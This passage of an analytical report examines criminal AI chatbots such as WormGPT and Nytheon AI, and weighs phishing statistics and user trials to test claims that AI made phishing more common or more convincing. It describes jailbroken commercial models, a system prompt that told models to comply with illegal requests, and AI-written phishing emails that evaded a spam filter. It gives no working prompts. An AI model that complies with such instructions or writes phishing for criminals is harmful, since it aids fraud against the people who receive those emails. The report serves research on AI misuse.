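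The clearest open-weight case is Nytheon AI, a website on the anonymous Tor network. Simonovich examined its code and traffic for *Uncovering Nytheon AI* (2025) and found six models derived from freely available ones, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Five of them shared a long system prompt that told them to comply with illegal requests. The operators appeared to run the models themselves, so no AI company could have closed their account. But customers could have downloaded similar models for free. Nytheon mostly sold the convenience of having text, code and image tools in one place and being able to connect them to outside services.

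CyberScoop reported that products sold as WormGPT were usually built from open-source models, while Trend Micro thought the market depended on jailbroken commercial ones. These cases include both kinds, but there are too few to show which is more common. Rapid7 described a mixed market of wrappers, altered open-weight models and stolen accounts, but did not estimate the share of each. It said that at the cheap end of the market, criminals often used free tools or stolen access to ordinary AI services instead of a criminal chatbot.

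### How much control the providers used

Commercial models are safer than open-weight ones only if their providers use the control they have. For example, when OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working, while FreedomGPT, which used an open-weight model, was still available in March.

In late 2023, Lin and colleagues reported the malicious chatbots they had found on Poe and FlowGPT to the two platforms. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still online. Nearly all of these ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

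Google's February 2026 report described HONESTCUE, a malicious program that requested pieces of code from Gemini while running. Google conceded that the requests would probably not look malicious to anyone who did not know what the code was for. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' point that a provider cannot always tell a criminal's request from a programmer's.

Google can see misuse of Gemini in detail, but not misuse of a model running on a criminal's own computer. Its reports are good evidence about Xanthorox but reveal little about the size of the open-weight market.

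The models behind these products have improved a lot since Lin and colleagues' tests. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described attackers using generative models on an "industrial" scale. Google also announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it believed the exploit was developed with the help of AI. The failed exploits of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a wrapper could produce today. A wrapper improves whenever its seller switches to a better model, but the customer's best alternative improves too, so a better wrapper does not necessarily add more to what criminals could do without it.

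Open-weight models have improved as well. Most companies and advocacy groups that responded to NTIA's consultation estimated that these models were six to 18 months behind the best commercial ones. The lag hardly matters for some crimes. Lin and colleagues found that even the two open-weight models of 2023 could write readable phishing emails. If commercial models become harder to jailbreak, open-weight models will become the best option for more criminals, and publishing weights will add more risk even if the open-weight models stay the same.

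## Whether phishing grew in volume or improved in quality

The chatbots of 2023 wrote exploits that failed, but several could write a readable email, so they were more likely to help with phishing than with hacking. People who said that AI was making phishing worse could mean that criminals were sending more messages, writing more convincing ones, or reaching new victims by translating messages into languages they could not write. Trend Micro's researchers had attributed the last of these benefits to ChatGPT. Any of the three changes could happen without the others, and each needs different evidence.

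### SlashNext's 1,265 percent

The most alarming figure on volume came from SlashNext, the company that had tested WormGPT. On 30 October 2023, it announced that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265 percent (SlashNext, 2023). Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, said it was "not a coincidence" that such a large rise happened in the period when ChatGPT came out.

The announcement reports the rise "since Q4 2022", using data from that quarter through the third quarter of 2023. The baseline therefore seems to be a single quarter, and ChatGPT came out two months into it. Without earlier data, the figure cannot show whether phishing was already rising before ChatGPT. The announcement also calls a 967 percent rise in password-stealing messages year-on-year, but that comparison would require data from before the 12 months the announcement covers.

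SlashNext said it detected an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day, but did not give the number at the start or end of the period. If the growth was steady from quarter to quarter, that average implies a rise from about 5,500 a day to about 74,000. These numbers are small for the industry. According to Security Magazine's *Phishing attempts increased by 40% in 2023*, Kaspersky blocked more than 709 million phishing attacks that year, or about 1.9 million a day. The two companies may count attacks differently, but with numbers this small, a few large campaigns against SlashNext's customers could have multiplied its total without much effect on other companies' totals.

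Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it had checked. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether phishing made up a larger share of the mail or SlashNext was checking more mail, possibly because it had new customers.

Harr's argument about the cause has another weakness. ChatGPT was available to criminals everywhere, so if it had increased phishing more than tenfold, other companies and organisations should have seen a similar rise, but Kaspersky's count rose by only 40 percent.

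### What the independent counts show

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, has one of the longest-running counts of phishing attacks. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* recorded 1,350,037 attacks in the quarter that SlashNext used as its base. The count peaked at 1,624,144 in the next quarter, then fell to 999,956 by the third quarter of 2023, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023). APWG's count therefore fell by 26 percent over the period in which SlashNext reported its huge rise. The Cybercrime Information Center and OpSec Security also saw phishing decline in the first half of 2023.

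APWG and SlashNext were measuring different things, however. APWG counts phishing websites, and it counts each site once no matter how many emails link to it. Its count would also miss most business email compromise, which often uses no website and which SlashNext said made up 68 percent of the phishing emails it saw. But APWG also counts the different subject lines in the phishing emails people report, and that number fell too, from more than 40,000 a month in early 2023 to about 32,000 that summer.

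Causes unrelated to AI can change these numbers substantially. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) attributes part of the fall to Freenom, which stopped giving away free web addresses in January 2023. Phishers had used Freenom's addresses for 14 percent of attacks worldwide in past years. The loss of these addresses could have hidden a modest increase due to AI, but 14 percent is too small a share to explain the whole decline or hide a tenfold rise.

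The FBI's figures on business email compromise measure the harm more directly, because they count victims' complaints and losses. The table combines both series. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The 2022 figures are also the FBI's, as reproduced in UMACHA's *Insights from the FBI’s 2023 IC3 Report* and by the website Social Catfish.

| Year | Phishing attacks (APWG) | Business email compromise complaints (FBI) | Reported losses (FBI) |
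|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.74 million | 21,832 | $2.74 billion |
| 2023 | 4.99 million | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 3.76 million | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 3.8 million | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

APWG's count of phishing attacks and the reported losses to business email compromise both grew faster before ChatGPT's release than after it. APWG's count rose by two thirds in 2022, from about 2.85 million attacks in 2021, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. Losses to business email compromise rose by 47 percent between 2020 and 2022, but by only 11 percent between 2022 and 2025, roughly in line with American inflation. The average loss per complaint barely changed, from about $126,000 in 2022 to $123,000 in 2025.

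Another FBI category, phishing and spoofing (faking the sender's identity), looks more worrying. Complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. More convincing phishing could explain this, but so could a few very large thefts or a change in which complaints go into the category. Losses in 2025 were still only about a fourteenth of those from business email compromise.

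The FBI's figures for 2025 were the first to count complaints that mention AI separately. They include 803 phishing and spoofing complaints, with losses of $10.3 million, and 135 business email compromise complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1 percent of all business email compromise losses. Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million out of $893 million, came from investment scams. These numbers are a poor guide to how much criminals use AI, because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote an email. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment scams do not realise AI was involved.

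Phishing increased in mid-2026. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) records 1,069,681 attacks, 10 percent more than in the previous quarter, and June was the busiest month since April 2023. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows a steeper rise of 43 percent in the phishing reports it collected, from 1.54 million in February–April to 2.2 million in May–July. But APWG's total was lower than the 1,130,393 attacks it recorded a year earlier, and a rise in 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots sold in 2023.

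APWG's collection has also become less reliable because some email systems now treat phishing messages as harmful and stop users from forwarding them to it. The number of email campaigns in its reports fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose again to 83,951. These swings may reflect changes in how many reports reached APWG as much as changes in what criminals were sending.

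AI may still have affected the volume of phishing. Email filters and staff training may have improved at the same time, and losses might have fallen if criminals had not used AI. But the counts rule out a general tenfold increase in phishing websites or reported losses.

### New victims through translation

There is less evidence on translation, because neither APWG nor the FBI breaks down its totals by language. A global total could stay level while criminals moved from English speakers to speakers of languages in which convincing scams had been rare.

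There are scattered signs of phishing in other languages. The security company Fortra, which supplies APWG with data on business email compromise, found that 9 percent of the scams it saw in the second quarter of 2026 were French-language messages asking tenants to pay their rent through a Canadian payment service. In 2025 the FBI received 5,764 complaints from Japan, more than from the United Kingdom. But French is widely spoken, and the Japanese figure covers every kind of internet crime. Neither figure has a comparison from before ChatGPT.

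A better test would compare the growth of phishing in languages such as Japanese or Finnish with its growth in English over the same years. If translation had let fraudsters reach new victims, phishing should have grown faster in the languages that few of them could write. Even that result would be stronger evidence that AI in general had helped than that criminal chatbots had, since ordinary chatbots and free translation websites can also translate an email.

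### How good the criminal products' emails were

Lin and colleagues included requests for phishing emails in their tests of nine criminal chatbots. They scored each reply on whether it looked like an email, whether it was easy to read, and whether it also got past OOPSpam, a commercial spam filter. They measured readability with the Gunning Fog Index, which is based on sentence length and the number of long words.

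| Product | Readable emails | Readable emails that passed the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | 100% | 67% |
| Evil-GPT | 93% | 27% |
| DarkGPT | 87% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | 87% | 13% |
| EscapeGPT | 50% | 25% |
| CodeGPT | 27% | 0% |
| BadGPT | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 0% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | 0% | 0% |

Both columns are percentages of all the replies to email requests. The researchers made only five such requests, three times each, so WolfGPT's 67 percent represents about ten emails.

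WolfGPT probably scored well because its emails were short. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other products, and contained about three words that the filter associates with spam, compared with about eight. WolfGPT ran on the older Davinci-002, so its score is not a sign of advanced technology. The scores also don't measure persuasion, so a short, clear email could pass both tests without fooling anyone.

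Lin and colleagues therefore tested the emails on people. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 83. Each person saw nine emails and nine websites, drawn at random from a pool of chatbot-written phishing, phishing from before GPT-3.5 was released, and legitimate examples. Participants said whether they thought each one was phishing.

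Participants recognised the chatbots' phishing emails more often than the older, human-written ones, answering correctly 192 times out of 246 (78 percent) compared with 174 out of 251 (69 percent). The gap is about 9 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent interval of 1 to 16 points. That interval treats every answer as independent, although each person judged several emails and the researchers used the same 30 emails of each kind throughout. The gap was larger for websites, with participants identifying 73 percent of the chatbots' phishing sites and 58 percent of the older ones.

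The requests from sellers' adverts may have put the chatbots at a disadvantage, because 77 percent of the resulting emails urgently demanded personal information or an action such as a money transfer, compared with 30 percent of the human-written emails. Most of the other human-written emails invited the recipient to make contact or open a document, which looks less suspicious. A criminal could have asked the same chatbot for a gentler email.

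The researchers also hid sender addresses and web links because the chatbots had not produced any, though recipients often use these to spot real phishing. And the participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than someone clearing an inbox at work. The study is reasonable evidence that the products' standard output was no better than ordinary phishing, but it does not rule out that a skilled user could get better results from them.

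Lin and colleagues then looked for signs that criminals had used the products. They compared their chatbots' emails with 71 real phishing emails dating from November 2022 onwards, using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. They set the threshold for a match at 0.9, but the highest score was 0.64 among the emails and 0.84 among 36,343 phishing webpages. None of the malicious code from their tests had appeared on VirusTotal before.

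This test could easily have missed widespread use. Seventy-one emails are a tiny sample of the phishing sent in those months. A language model also rarely produces the same text twice, and a criminal impersonating a particular supplier would have asked for a very different email from those in the adverts. The VirusTotal search was even stricter because it looked for identical files, so changing a single character would prevent a match.

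### Trials with mainstream models

Trials that send test emails and count clicks give better evidence about quality. *AI vs. human deceit* (2023), by Stephanie Carruthers, describes an early trial by IBM's X-Force security team. ChatGPT produced a phishing email in about five minutes with five prompts, while the team usually needed about 16 hours to prepare one. The team tested both kinds of email on employees of a healthcare company. The human-written email got 14 percent of recipients to click, and ChatGPT's got 11 percent. More recipients reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious, 59 percent compared with 52 percent.

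*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 112 participants. Generic phishing emails had click rates of 19 to 28 percent, compared with 30 to 44 percent for emails from OpenAI's GPT-4 and 69 to 79 percent for emails people wrote using a set of rules for deceiving readers. Combining GPT-4 with the rules gave 43 to 81 percent, a range too wide to show whether the model had helped or hurt.

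A year later, some of the same researchers automated the whole process. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues used AI to search for public information about each target and write a personal email. The AI's emails got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while generic phishing got 12 percent. The 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so either 54 percent figure could be off by about 20 points. The comparison with generic phishing also overstates how much AI improves quality, because much of the difference probably came from personalising the emails, which the human experts did equally well but with more of their own time.

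By 2025 there were signs that AI could write more effective phishing emails than people. Hoxhunt, a company that sells training against phishing, reported that its AI-written test emails were 31 percent less effective than those of its human experts in 2023, but 24 percent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt had improved its own software as well as switching to newer models, so the models alone did not account for the change. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen report that AI-written emails deceived 11 percent of 108 older volunteers. The trial shows that such emails can work on a vulnerable group, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it does not measure how much AI helped.

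All of these trials tested mainstream models or software built on them, not WormGPT. AI could therefore make phishing more convincing even if a criminal chatbot added nothing. If a template got 12 of every 100 recipients to click and an email from ChatGPT got 30, one from WormGPT would have to get more than 30 to be an improvement. WormGPT's seller said it ran on GPT-J, a much smaller model than ChatGPT's.

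### When cheap messages pay

Criminals do not need better emails to profit from AI if it makes the emails cheap enough. A fraudster's profit is roughly:

profit = number of messages × (chance of success × takings per victim − cost per message)

Suppose a fraudster spends $500 on a campaign and takes $1,000 from each victim. Emails written by hand cost him $5 each in time, so he can send 100. If 1 percent succeed, he finds one victim and makes a profit of $500. With AI, each email costs 10 cents, so he can send 5,000. Even if the success rate falls to 0.1 percent, he finds five victims and makes a profit of $4,500.

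AI would save nothing for an attacker who was already sending template emails at the same 10 cents each. It saves the most on messages that used to need individual attention, such as the personalized emails in the 2024 trial.

Finding more victims helps only if he can collect the money. If he has only enough bank accounts to receive payments from two victims, he would send 2,000 AI-written emails for $200 and make $1,800, well short of $4,500. Mass mailings are also easier for filters to recognise, which could push the success rate below 0.1 percent.

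Some data on business email compromise fits this pattern of more attempts for smaller sums. Fortra's figures in the APWG report for late 2023 show 24 percent more attempts to obtain wire transfers than in the previous quarter, while the average demand fell 64 percent to $56,195. Fortra did not attribute the change to AI, and one group can greatly affect its numbers. The gang Scripted Sparrow accounted for much of the 88 percent rise in such attempts in the second quarter of 2026.

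Many criminals do not seem to have used AI to improve their messages. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and described them as largely "low-effort, generic outreach messages". Fraudsters sending such messages would have had little reason to pay for WormGPT.
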